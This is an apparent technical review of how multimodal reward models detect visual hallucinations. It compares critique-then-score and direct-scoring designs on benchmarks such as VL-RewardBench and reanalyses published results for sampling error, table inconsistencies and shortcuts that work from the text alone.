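Overall accuracy rose from 0.75 without critiques to 0.85 with expanded reasons. Zhang and colleagues used a fifth of their training data for ablation studies, probably including this comparison. If so, the advantage might be smaller on the full data, since it shrank in the text experiments.

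The test set has only 170 pairs. The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent pairs is √(a(1 − a) / n), which is 0.033 for the model without critiques and 0.027 for the one with expanded reasons. If the two results are treated as independent, the 10-point difference between them has a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 18 points. The smaller gain from human reasons to expanded reasons, from 0.79 to 0.85, could be sampling noise.

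That interval is approximate. Both models judged the same pairs, which usually makes the estimated difference more precise. But the fractions in the table (multiples of a tenth in four categories and of a sixth in safety) imply that the pairs come from only about 46 questions, and pairs from the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between such pairs were 0.3, the interval would widen to about −1 to 21 points.

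The table also likely contains an error. For the model without critiques, the categories add up to 8 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 6 = 26 fully correct questions out of 46, which is 0.57, not the printed 0.50. The other overall figures match their categories. With 0.57 as the baseline, human reasons brought no improvement on this stricter measure, and expanded reasons brought a gain of 11 points (five questions) instead of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues report.

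Long answers account for most of the improvement. The printed accuracies are consistent with 37 pairs in this category. The model without critiques got 26 of them right, and the model with expanded reasons got all 37. The number of fully correct questions rose from four to all ten. If critiques made no difference, all six changed questions would change in the same direction about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than 3% suggests, because this was the largest change among five categories. An improvement here is still plausible, because long answers are mostly detailed descriptions, and a critique can check their claims one at a time.

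Accuracy on short answers fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The category has 34 pairs, so the drop amounts to three pairs, too few to show that critiques reduced accuracy.

### Reference critiques in training and at test

MM-RLHF-Reward trains its scoring head with teacher forcing, the method that eliminated the 8B Critique-out-Loud model's entire advantage. Zhang and colleagues chose it to keep the noise of early, poor critiques out of training. According to the calculation with the 99% and 80% critiques, some of that noise is useful, because the head learns from it how much to trust a critique.

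Two of their results may come from a reward head that relies too heavily on critiques. On short answers, the model did slightly worse with its own critiques than the direct scoring model did with none, yet it ranked every pair correctly when given reference critiques. Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques lowered accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the occasional inaccurate critique among the samples. Neither result is strong evidence, and the first rests on those same three pairs.

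The overall result is still evidence to the contrary, because the model beat direct scoring despite the mismatch. But the test may have been lenient. Its questions come from the same dataset as the training questions, so the model's critiques of them may be unusually close to the reference critiques. Critique-out-Loud was tested on RewardBench, which was less similar to its training data. MM-RLHF-Reward did much worse on outside material, with an accuracy of 50.45% on the VL-RewardBench hallucination subset. A direct test would be to repeat the training with Ankner and colleagues' second step, so that the head learns from the model's own critiques, and leave everything else unchanged.

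The rise from 0.85 to 0.93 with reference critiques may be weaker evidence of how much critique quality matters than Zhang and colleagues take it to be. The people who wrote those critiques also supplied the labels, and their guidelines asked them to note whether an answer was incorrect or contained hallucinated content. For a short factual question, the critique "the answer is incorrect" is nearly the label itself, so the scoring head can rank the pair from the wording of the critiques without using the photograph.

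In the kitchen example, a person has looked at the table, seen no vase and written that down. If the model then scores A well above B, that shows it can read what the person wrote. So 0.93, the accuracy this scoring head reaches when a human has checked the image, is best treated as an upper bound. It isn't evidence that writing critiques improves the model's own perception.

The results by category mostly fit this reading. With reference critiques, accuracy reached 1.00 on multiple choice, long answers and short answers, but only 0.69 on safety. Either the reasons in the safety critiques revealed less about the right answer, or the head had not learned to use them. Blanking out the images would show how much the head depends on the text. If accuracy stayed near 0.93, the images were contributing almost nothing to that score.

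## How the detection of visual hallucinations is measured

MM-RLHF-Reward ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly on its developers' own test but only 50.45% on the hallucination subset of VL-RewardBench, about the same as guessing. The meaning of the second figure depends on how VL-RewardBench's developers chose the pairs and on what counts as detection.

Papers use "hallucination detection" for two tasks. In ranking, the model has to put a faithful answer above an unfaithful one. In flagging, it has to decide whether the image supports a single answer, sentence or phrase.

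A model can rank answers perfectly within each pair and still be bad at flagging errors. Suppose a direct scoring model gives kitchen answer A a score of 1.4 and answer B, with the invented vase, 0.4. For a photograph of a street, it gives a faithful answer 0.1 and an unfaithful one −0.9. It has ranked both pairs correctly. To flag errors, a developer has to choose a cutoff and reject every answer below it. A cutoff of 0.5 rejects answer B but also the faithful street answer, and a cutoff of 0 accepts both. No cutoff gets more than three of the four answers right. Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent this, because its loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt.

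Ranking also requires less knowledge, since a reward model could prefer A for its length alone. If both answers contain errors, a correct ranking still puts an unfaithful answer first. Best-of-N selection needs only ranking, but a developer who wants to know whether the selected answer is free of hallucinations needs a model that can flag them.

### How VL-RewardBench selects its pairs

VL-RewardBench tests ranking with 1,250 pairs of answers, of which 749 test hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. The hallucination pairs come from three existing datasets. In POVID, errors were inserted into good descriptions, for example by changing five cows to six. RLHF-V contains human preference labels, and RLAIF-V relies on an automatic procedure that breaks the judgement of an answer's faithfulness into smaller parts.

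Li and colleagues wanted hard pairs, so they had four small vision-language models judge every candidate pair from the hallucination and general datasets. Each model judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept only the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong by majority vote over its three judgments. Three of the authors then checked the labels by hand, and two more reviewed the result. They discarded pairs with wrong labels, pairs with two incorrect answers and pairs that differed only in style, which left 932.

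Some wrong labels remain. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) prints one mislabelled pair, in which the image shows many tracks in the snow but the label favours the answer that describes a single one. One example isn't enough to estimate the error rate, but it means a perfect judge would score below 100%.

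The judge sees the image, the question and both answers. The prompt lists four criteria (accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance) and tells the judge to explain its reasoning on each before giving a verdict. Completeness could favour answer B, which mentions more objects. Li and colleagues collect five verdicts per pair, again in random order, and use the majority verdict. Because the prompt has every judge write out its reasoning, their main results include no comparison of judges with and without written reasoning.

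### Why some models score far below 50%

Qwen2-VL-7B got only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, whereas guessing would get half right. It was one of the four models used to filter the pairs, so it had already misjudged all of them, and it scores above zero only because its verdicts vary between runs. Li and colleagues also tested six judges on unfiltered pairs from the same sources in the same proportions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

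| Judge | Unfiltered pairs | Hallucination subset | Reasoning pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.5 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8 | 31.8 | 56.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.3 | 41.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.0 | 59.6 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2 | 72.5 | 64.2 |

A low score on the hallucination subset therefore means that a judge makes the same mistakes as the four small models, not that it is usually wrong about images. Larger models from the same families can make these mistakes too. For example, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 32.8%.

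The filter also makes high scores harder to interpret. Reversing every Qwen2-VL-7B verdict would give a score of about 80.9% on the hallucination subset, well above GPT-4o's 67.6%. If the small models tend to be misled by some feature of the text, such as extra detail, a reward model that learns to penalise that feature could score much higher without getting any better at interpreting images.

Results on the unfiltered pairs also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' finding that judges are weaker at perception than at reasoning. All six judges did better on these pairs than on the reasoning pairs, with a gap of 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence for which ability is weaker, though the results don't prove that perception is easy, because many of the unfiltered pairs contain obvious errors.

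The filter may also explain an odd result about voting. GPT-4o's average accuracy over the three categories rose from 60.3% to 62.7% as the number of verdicts per pair went from one to seven, while Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B lost 1.7 and 2.6 points between one verdict and five. Li and colleagues suggest that only strong models benefit from extra computation. A simpler explanation is that majority voting amplifies a judge's existing tendency to be right or wrong, and both models that got worse score below 50% on average. If five independent verdicts on a pair are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68, but if each is right with probability 0.4, the majority's probability falls to 0.32.

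The same caution applies to the benchmark's main result about training. Li and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, the judge that Xiong and colleagues trained from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The version that scores answers one at a time reached 52.9%, 14.7 points above the untrained model, and the version that compares two answers reached 47.4%, 9.2 points above it. These figures cover only pairs for which Li and colleagues could extract a score from the critic's text. The untrained model scored 38.2%, and a close relative of it was in the filter. Training that only made its verdicts unrelated to the filter's would have raised it to about 50%, which is most of the larger gain. The experiment compares a trained judge with an untrained one, so it can't isolate the effect of written reasons either.

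On the hallucination pairs, scoring answers one at a time beat comparing them by 9.1 points. This is surprising, because a judge that sees both kitchen answers can tell from the text alone that they disagree about the vase. But the small models used in the filter also compared two answers, so the filter may have selected pairs on which comparison fails.

### Recent scores and their sampling error

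*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent of these score tables. The paper's own model, VL-MDR, is a direct scoring model. It uses the question to predict which of 21 criteria, such as object location or counting, matter most, then scores the answer on those and returns a weighted sum. The table below gives some of the paper's figures for the hallucination subset, with 95% intervals calculated from the number of pairs.

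| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Direct scoring model | 79.8 | 77.0–82.7 |
| VL-MDR | Direct scoring model | 75.2 | 72.1–78.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Generative judge, reasons first | 72.5 | 69.3–75.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model used as a judge | 70.7 | 67.4–74.0 |
| GPT-4o | General model used as a judge | 67.6 | 64.2–71.0 |
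| MM-RLHF-Reward | Critique-then-score model | 50.5 | 46.9–54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General model used as a judge | 21.8 | 18.8–24.7 |

A score of 78% on 749 pairs has a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 81%. If two models with scores near this level made independent errors, their scores would have to differ by about 4.2 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

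Comparing the two models pair by pair usually gives a more precise answer. If exactly one model is right on 112 of the 749 pairs (15%), the standard error of the gap is √112/749, or 1.4 points, so a gap of two standard errors, or 2.8 points, is enough to distinguish the models. This calculation requires each model's verdict on every pair, which a table of scores doesn't contain. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

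Skywork-VL-Reward still gets about 151 pairs wrong, so reward models of this size have room to improve on the test. *VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher 82.4% for its own 7B judge, and 83.6% after another round of training. It is unclear how much room is left for the strongest current systems, because the newest proprietary model in Chen and colleagues' table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

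VL-MDR's score also helps narrow down the cause of the earlier failures. Chen and colleagues built VL-MDR from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 21.8% as a judge, and froze the image encoder during training. Accuracy rose by 53 points even though the image vectors did not change. Either the vectors already contained the details that decide most of these pairs and the original judge failed to use them, or VL-MDR learned to recognise the better answer from its text.

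### When the training data share sources with the test

The second possibility is serious because many reward models train on the same datasets that supplied the test. Chen and colleagues draw their training data from seven collections, including RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, which are sources of the hallucination subset, and VLFeedback and WildVision, which supplied the general pairs. They keep a training pair only if all three judge models agree with its label. This probably removes some of the overlap by accident, since one judge, InternVL3-78B, agrees with the label on only 52.5% of the hallucination subset. It could still leave up to about half of any test pairs that were in the unfiltered data.

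Removing exact duplicates would not fully solve the problem. Each dataset has its own way of producing the worse answer, and a reward model can learn to recognise the result. In one POVID pair, the question is whether a girl with a horse is indoors or outdoors. The correct answer places her indoors, by some fencing in a barn. The corrupted answer places her "clearly outdoors" on a leisurely stroll, and adds a pond, a sandy beach and bright sunlight. A model trained on many such corruptions could pick the plainer answer without the photograph.

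In *VL-GENRM*, Zhang and colleagues checked their training data for overlap with VL-RewardBench. They turned the text of each training example into a vector of word weights, in which rare words count for more, and recorded its highest similarity to any example in the benchmark. They did the same for RLHF-V as a baseline, and concluded that data from the same distribution does not fully explain their gains. The check is useful but weak, because it ignores the images and because RLHF-V, itself one of the benchmark's sources, is a lenient baseline. Some of the losing answers in their training data also come from a method much like POVID's, in which a language model replaces objects in a correct description, for example changing a zebra to a deer.

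### Passing the test without looking at the image

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) calls such cues "unimodal spurious correlations", meaning shortcuts that a multimodal reward model learns from text alone. The paper describes two ways to look for them, removing the images from the training pairs and removing them from the test pairs. These shortcuts gave high accuracy on data like the training data but generalised poorly to other data. One would therefore expect a shortcut to go unnoticed when a model scores highly on a test that shares sources with its training data.

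Answer length is the most obvious shortcut a model could use to pick the better answer. Li and colleagues found that the difference in word count between the better and the worse answer is centred on zero, so a rule such as "prefer the shorter answer" should gain little on the benchmark as a whole. But that result covers all 1,250 pairs, including 318 reasoning pairs whose lengths they matched to within 10%, so the hallucination subset could be less balanced.

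Another candidate is informativeness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* includes a prompt with no image and an instruction to ignore correctness and choose the more informative answer. For the kitchen pair, this would be B, because of the vase. If a judge's ordinary verdicts mostly match its verdicts under this prompt, the photograph probably has little effect on how it judges.

The most direct check is to run the whole test again without the images. The result needs a correction for guessing, and *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), which concerns question answering, gives one:

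retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

For pairs, chance accuracy is 50%. A reward model that scores 78% with images and 64% without them seems to keep 82% of its accuracy, but after subtracting chance from both scores, the figure is 0.14/0.28, or 50%. Two question-answering benchmarks in that paper had nearly equal uncorrected ratios, 0.83 and 0.85, but corrected ratios of 0.27 and 0.66. Li and colleagues report no run without images, and Chen and colleagues' score table doesn't include one, so it is unknown how much of these hallucination scores depends on the photograph.

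Results from related tasks suggest that it could be well below 100%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions about images with the images removed, and at least one model answered correctly on 46% of them. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since a question counted if any one of the five models got it right. *OSReward* (2026) tested reward models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, using screenshots and a written log of the agent's thoughts and actions. Removing the log changed 22.7% of the verdicts, three times as many as any change to the screenshots did.

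Preference training may weaken a model's visual perception. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a 2B model trained on human preferences between generated images. The model predicted those preferences well, but its accuracy on tests of visual understanding fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. On WhatsUp, one of these tests, it fell 18 points. The model judges images, so the result may not apply to models that judge descriptions of images.

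### Tests that score a single response

Several benchmarks, including MHal-Detect and AMBER HalDet, test flagging specifically. In these two, the detector is given an image and a sentence or phrase and must say whether the image supports the text. For answer B, it should accept the laptop and the cups and flag the vase. The usual measures are precision (the share of the detector's positive verdicts that are correct), recall (the share of actual positives that it finds) and F1, their harmonic mean.

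In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used both tests on their own small reward model. The model converts the image and the phrase into one vector each and scores the phrase by how similar the vectors are, without generating any text. They compared it with two existing models of the same kind. All figures are percentages. The last column was calculated from their other figures for this report.

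| Test | Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share of positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMBER HalDet | FG-CLIP | 53.1 | 48.8 | 93.6 | 64.2 | 45 |
| AMBER HalDet | Open-CLIP | 75.0 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 84.7 | 78 |
| AMBER HalDet | Their reward model | 80.5 | 88.9 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 87 |
| MHal-Detect | FG-CLIP | 60.6 | 53.6 | 85.9 | 66.1 | 45 |
| MHal-Detect | Open-CLIP | 68.9 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 75 |
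| MHal-Detect | Their reward model | 72.0 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 82 |

The reported figures, which favor the new model, can't all be right as standard measures on a single set of examples. With precision P and recall R, the share of positive examples in a test must be (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P). This share should be the same for every detector on the same test, but the figures for AMBER HalDet imply shares from 45% to 87%. The paper also calls hallucinated phrases positive in one passage and supported phrases positive in another.

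F1 depends heavily on the share of positives. If 87% of the AMBER examples were positive, a detector that labeled them all positive would have an accuracy of 87% and an F1 of 93%, both better than the new model's results. Pairwise accuracy doesn't have this problem, since guessing always gives 50%.

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find errors within a longer text. The model receives a chain of reasoning about an image, with errors inserted into some of the steps, and marks each step 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. One task covers objects that the reasoning invents or overlooks, another covers wrong attributes such as colour or size, and a third covers wrong spatial relations. GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 62.4% over eight tasks of this kind. Some of the eight, such as the one on redundant steps, don't involve hallucination, so the average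 is only a rough guide to how well GPT-4o detects visual hallucinations.

To limit shortcuts, Ruan and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B try to answer every source question without the image and dropped the ones it got right. However, this filter doesn't cover the errors inserted later. If one step of the reasoning mentions a vase and all the others describe a table with only a laptop and two cups, a model could flag the odd step from the text alone.

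## Critique and direct scoring compared on the same training data

A clean test of whether critiques help a reward model catch hallucinations would train the same model twice on the same preference pairs, once with critiques and once without. *BaseReward* (Zhang et al., September 2025) comes close. It compares several designs trained on the same set of about 200,000 preference pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the default starting model. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and the longer reasoning that some of the designs are trained to imitate.

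Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) assembled this dataset four months earlier in *R1-Reward*. It contains about 106,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and 100,000 from four other collections, including RLAIF-V and POVID. The table gives percentage accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Model | Answers seen at once | Hallucination | General | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring model | One | 78.4 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
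| Critique-then-score model | One | 66.1 | 65.3 | 56.9 |
| Generative judge that writes only "1" or "2" | Two | 77.2 | 77.1 | 65.1 |
| Generative judge with long reasoning, supervised training only | Two | 72.3 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| The same judge after reinforcement learning | Two | 85.7 | 63.8 | 64.8 |

The critique model did worse than the direct scoring model in every category, trailing by 12.3 points on hallucination. Similarly, a judge trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning scored 4.9 points lower on hallucination and 17 points lower on general pairs than one that wrote only a digit.

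Reinforcement learning reversed this on hallucination, raising the reasoning judge from 72.3% to 85.7%, 7.3 points above direct scoring. Zhang and colleagues remark that direct scoring is generally comparable to or better than long reasoning on hallucination, but this is true only of the judge with supervised training alone.

Supervised reasoning lowered scores, possibly because the models copied GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o itself scores only 67.6% as a judge on the hallucination subset. The two models trained to imitate its text, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.1% and 72.3%, while the two trained only on labels scored 77.2% and 78.4%.

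The gain from reinforcement learning may not come entirely from better reasoning. That stage made five more passes over the hard pairs, where GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to reach the right verdict or failed three times. The direct scoring model and the judge that writes only a digit had no such stage, and extra training on the same pairs might have helped them too.

### The hallucination scores seem to cover 448 pairs

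The judge trained by reinforcement learning scored 85.71% on the benchmark's 749 hallucination pairs, 63.84% on its 183 general pairs and 64.78% on its 318 reasoning pairs. Weighted by the number of pairs, these scores give an overall accuracy of 77.2%, but the reported figure is 71.92%.

The discrepancy disappears if the groups contain 448 hallucination pairs, 484 general pairs and 318 reasoning pairs. The judge would then be right on 384, 309 and 206 of them respectively, for a total of 899 out of 1,250, or exactly 71.92%. The same group sizes reproduce the overall score of the final BaseReward model. The simplest explanation is that the evaluation code counted about 300 hallucination pairs as general ones, perhaps by putting one source dataset in the wrong category.

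This matters for the comparison, because the judge did much worse than the direct scoring model on the "general" group. The hallucination and general groups together make 932 pairs however one divides them, and these include all 749 hallucination pairs. Weighting the scores in the table by group size gives the following accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy on the 932 pairs (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Direct scoring model | 79.1 |
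| Generative judge that writes only "1" or "2" | 77.1 |
| Long reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 74.4 |
| Long reasoning, supervised training only | 65.9 |
| Critique-then-score model | 65.7 |

The judge trained by reinforcement learning is now 4.7 points behind direct scoring. Its lead on hallucination therefore depends on which pairs are counted. The published figures don't show which model is better on all 749 hallucination pairs. If each model did as well on the misplaced pairs as on the rest of the general group, the direct scoring model would score about 79% and the judge about 77%.

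The critique model's deficit is similar under both groupings, at 12.3 points on the 448 pairs and 13.4 on the 932. If the two models made independent errors, the standard error of the 12.3-point gap would be 3.0 points, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain it. The loss from supervised reasoning is less certain on the 448 pairs, where it is 4.9 points, less than two standard errors, but it grows to 11 points on the 932 pairs.

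### Which scoring head each model used

The critique may still not be the cause, because the two models may have had different scoring heads. A one-layer head computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the trunk's last state h:

r = w · h + b

A two-layer head first combines those numbers into new ones and applies an activation function, a fixed curve that makes the result non-linear:

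r = v · f(Wh)

One such function is SiLU, f(z) = z · σ(z). Zhang and colleagues trained direct scoring models with seven different heads.

| Layers | Activation | Hallucination | General | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 67.4 | 79.1 | 64.5 |
| 2 | None | 68.8 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| 2 | Tanh | 76.7 | 78.9 | 64.5 |
| 2 | SiLU | 79.7 | 79.1 | 67.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 67.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 |
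| 4 | SiLU | 63.4 | 76.9 | 65.4 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.2 | 78.3 | 66.7 |

Changing only the head moved the hallucination score from 63.4% to 79.7%, a larger difference than the one between direct scoring and critiques. With a one-layer head, a direct scoring model got 67.4%, 1.3 points above the critique model.

The direct scoring model in the main comparison almost certainly had the two-layer SiLU head, although Zhang and colleagues describe the design as having a linear head. The model's scores of 78.4, 79.8 and 68.6 are close to those of the two-layer SiLU model in all three categories. They are also identical to the scores of a direct scoring model from a later experiment, for which Zhang and colleagues used the two-layer SiLU head by default.

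The paper doesn't state which head the reimplemented critique model had. The original in *MM-RLHF* builds on a linear head, so the reimplementation may have one too. If it does, the fair comparison on the 448 hallucination pairs is 67.4% against 66.1%, a difference of six pairs.

But a difference in heads would account for less than half of the 13.4-point gap. With a one-layer head, the direct scoring model still gets 73.5% on the 932 pairs, against 65.7% for the critique model. It leads by 13.8 points on general pairs and 7.6 on reasoning pairs.

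The results for the heads also suggest that these hallucination scores are unstable. Two layers with no activation between them can only compute a weighted sum, as one layer does, and the two versions score about the same. But adding a third layer to the best head lowers the hallucination score by 12.5 points, a fourth lowers it by another 3.8, and a fifth raises it by 9.8. It is hard to see why depth would have this effect. General scores stay between 76.9% and 79.1% throughout.

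Each of the seven heads has only one reported score, so some of the difference between them may be chance variation between training runs. If so, part of the gap between one direct scoring model and one critique model could be chance too. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best head by its scores on the benchmarks used in the comparison, which favours the direct scoring model if they didn't select the critique model the same way.

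### An earlier comparison with the opposite result

Zhang and colleagues had already compared the two designs in *R1-Reward*, and the critique model did better in most cases. The two papers share a first author and several other authors. Both experiments used the same 200,000 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and critiques from GPT-4o. The direct scoring model in the earlier experiment had a two-layer head. *R1-Reward* singles out hallucination as a strength of the critique model and says the critiques are the likely reason.

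The most plausible explanation for the reversal is that the direct scoring model got better between May and September. In *R1-Reward*, the reasoning judge with supervised training only also beat direct scoring. In *BaseReward*, the same kind of judge averages 64.1% over the three VL-RewardBench categories, while direct scoring averages 75.6%, or 68.6% with the worst of the seven heads. If the judge was about as good in both papers, something besides the number of layers must have improved the direct scoring model, possibly the learning rate or the activation function.

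Whether critique outperforms direct scoring seems to depend on how much effort went into the direct scoring model. *BaseReward* is mainly a study of how to build direct scoring models, and it tunes the head, regularisation and data for that purpose. It describes no similar search for the critique model.

The reimplementation also differs from the original in the source of its critiques. Zhang and colleagues say in *BaseReward* that the original, which learned from human annotations, performed slightly better than their reimplementation. That is true on Multimodal RewardBench, a separate test with 5,000 examples, where the original averages 67.1% and the reimplementation 63.9%. On VL-RewardBench hallucination pairs, however, the reimplementation scores 66.1% and the original 50.45%. The original also started from a different model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so neither comparison isolates the effect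 of human critiques.

The reimplementation may also have used teacher forcing, as the original did, which lowered the 8B Critique-out-Loud model's score on text by 5.6 points. If so, some of the reimplementation's deficit comes from teacher forcing and would not apply to critique models whose head is trained on text they generate.

A better experiment would give both designs the two-layer SiLU head, train the critique model's head on self-generated critiques, and repeat each run several times. It would need only a few more runs of a 7B model.

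### Changing only the training data

Zhang and colleagues also trained direct scoring models, which generate no text, on different datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The hallucination and general scores come from VL-RewardBench, and the safety scores come from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination | General | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMPR | 2 million | 95.5 | 80.0 | 97.7 |
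| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 92.4 | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| The common 200,000 pairs | 200,000 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 38.2 |
| Ultra-Hard, text only | 63,000 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| Mixed text sources | 63,000 | 61.6 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Tulu-3, text only | 65,000 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 94.7 |
| Olmo-2, text only | 378,000 | 57.6 | 72.5 | 85.4 |

Hallucination scores range from 57.6% to 95.5%, a spread about three times the gap between direct scoring and critiques. Direct scoring models trained on RLAIF-V or MMPR also score higher than the judge trained by reinforcement learning, which scores 85.7%. The amount of training data isn't the main reason, since RLAIF-V has fewer than half as many pairs as the common dataset, which includes a sample of RLAIF-V.

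The 92.4% is partly due to a match between the training and test data, because RLAIF-V is one of the sources of the hallucination pairs. On the 932 pairs, the model trained on RLAIF-V gets 81.7%, only 2.6 points more than the one trained on the common dataset, because its losses on the "general" group cancel most of its gains on the 448 pairs. The model trained on MMPR has a clearer advantage on the 932 pairs, at 87.4%.

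Models trained on text alone reached 57.6% to 62.6%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training when it has to answer "1" or "2" (58.3%). These models still receive the photograph when they score an answer, but their preference training did not teach them to check answers against it. The critique model reached 66.1%, which is closer to their results than to that of the direct scoring model trained on the same images.

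Even the choice of examples within one dataset can change the result. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained two probes, small networks that compute scores from another model's internal states. It paired image captions with altered versions and ranked the pairs by how much the alteration reduced the caption's similarity to the image, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images and text. One probe learned from the quarter of pairs with the largest reductions and the other from the quarter with the smallest, with 15,000 pairs each.

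The two probes scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4% on hallucination pairs, and 63.4% and 56.8% on reasoning pairs. A different selection from the same data raised the hallucination score by 6.4 points, about half the gap between direct scoring and critiques, and lowered the reasoning score by 6.6 points.

### Safety and coding

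Models that write critiques before scoring did better on Multimodal RewardBench than models that score directly, mainly in safety and coding. The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results, in per cent, for the models trained on the common dataset.

| Model | Average | Safety | Coding | Questions about images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring model | 64.5 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 84.3 |
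| Critique-then-score model | 63.9 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Judge that writes only "1" or "2", untrained | 64.4 | 77.6 | 59.6 | 77.7 |
| Judge that writes only "1" or "2", trained | 69.3 | 75.3 | 55.5 | 83.9 |
| Long reasoning, supervised training only | 72.5 | 95.7 | 57.4 | 83.8 |
| Long reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 99.6 | 79.6 | 86.5 |

The critique model beats direct scoring by 35.6 points on safety, but probably not because of the critiques. The untrained judge outputs only a single digit and scores almost as high as the critique model. The direct scoring model scores 42.9%, which is worse than guessing, and its training pairs seem to be the cause. In the data table, direct scoring models trained on MMPR or Tulu-3 score 97.7% and 94.7% on safety.

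Long reasoning seems to improve judgments about safety. Two judges trained on the same pairs and saw the same input, but the one that reasoned at length scored 95.7% on safety, compared with 75.3% for the other. Deciding whether a model should have refused a request partly involves applying rules, which a judge can do in words. On questions about images, the two judges scored about the same (83.9% and 83.8%).

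Coding provides the strongest evidence for reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy there from 57.4% to 79.6%. No other model in either experiment scores close to that. Zhang and colleagues attribute the generative judges' advantage in safety and coding to knowledge the language model already has, and suggest that direct scoring could match them with suitable data. Their results support this for safety, but none of their datasets closed the gap in coding, where the final BaseReward model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, still scores only 50.3%.

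Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The direct scoring model appears again in the data experiment with the same VL-RewardBench scores, but its coding score there is 57.2% instead of 49.3%, and its safety score is 38.2% instead of 42.9%.

### Comparing published models

Published reward models seem to offer many more comparisons, but each model differs from the others in several ways at once.

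| Model | Design | Starting model | Training pairs | Hallucination (%) | Pairs behind the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Critique-then-score | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | About 120,000 | 50.45 | 448 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Direct scoring | InternLM-XComposer2.5, 7B | Over 1 million | 62.5 | 749 |
| BaseReward | Direct scoring | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8 million | 92.19 | 448 |

The last column is inferred from the overall scores, as it was for the judge trained by reinforcement learning. It implies that the 12-point gap between MM-RLHF-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward is between results on different sets of pairs. Its similarity to the 12.3 points in the controlled comparison is a coincidence.

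Even on identical pairs, the gap would not isolate the effect of critiques, because IXC-2.5-Reward has a different trunk and about eight times as much training data. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also describes design choices that could affect how the model treats long, detailed answers. The scoring head averages the states at all tokens instead of using only the last one. The developers also removed training pairs in which the better answer was much longer than the worse one, so that the model would not learn to reward length. This could affect the score of the longer kitchen answer, B, as much as a critique could.

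The two direct scoring models in the table differ by almost 30 points. When Zhang and colleagues trained BaseReward on the same data but started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, its hallucination score was 84.82%, so the starting model alone made a difference of 7.4 points. The two versions of the critique design, MM-RLHF-Reward and the reimplementation, also differ by almost 16 points.

Published scores for the same model can also differ. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports a hallucination score of 65.3% for IXC-2.5-Reward, compared with the 62.5% reported elsewhere, and 80.0% for its own model.

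The more recent *Rationale Matters* (2026) has the same problem. It presents a generative judge that first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. The judge scores 93.08% on hallucination, against 85.71% for the R1-Reward judge. The paper suggests that writing rubrics makes the judge more sensitive to factual errors. That may be right, but the two judges were also trained differently, and BaseReward scores within a point of the new judge without writing anything.

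### Critiques and hallucinations in text

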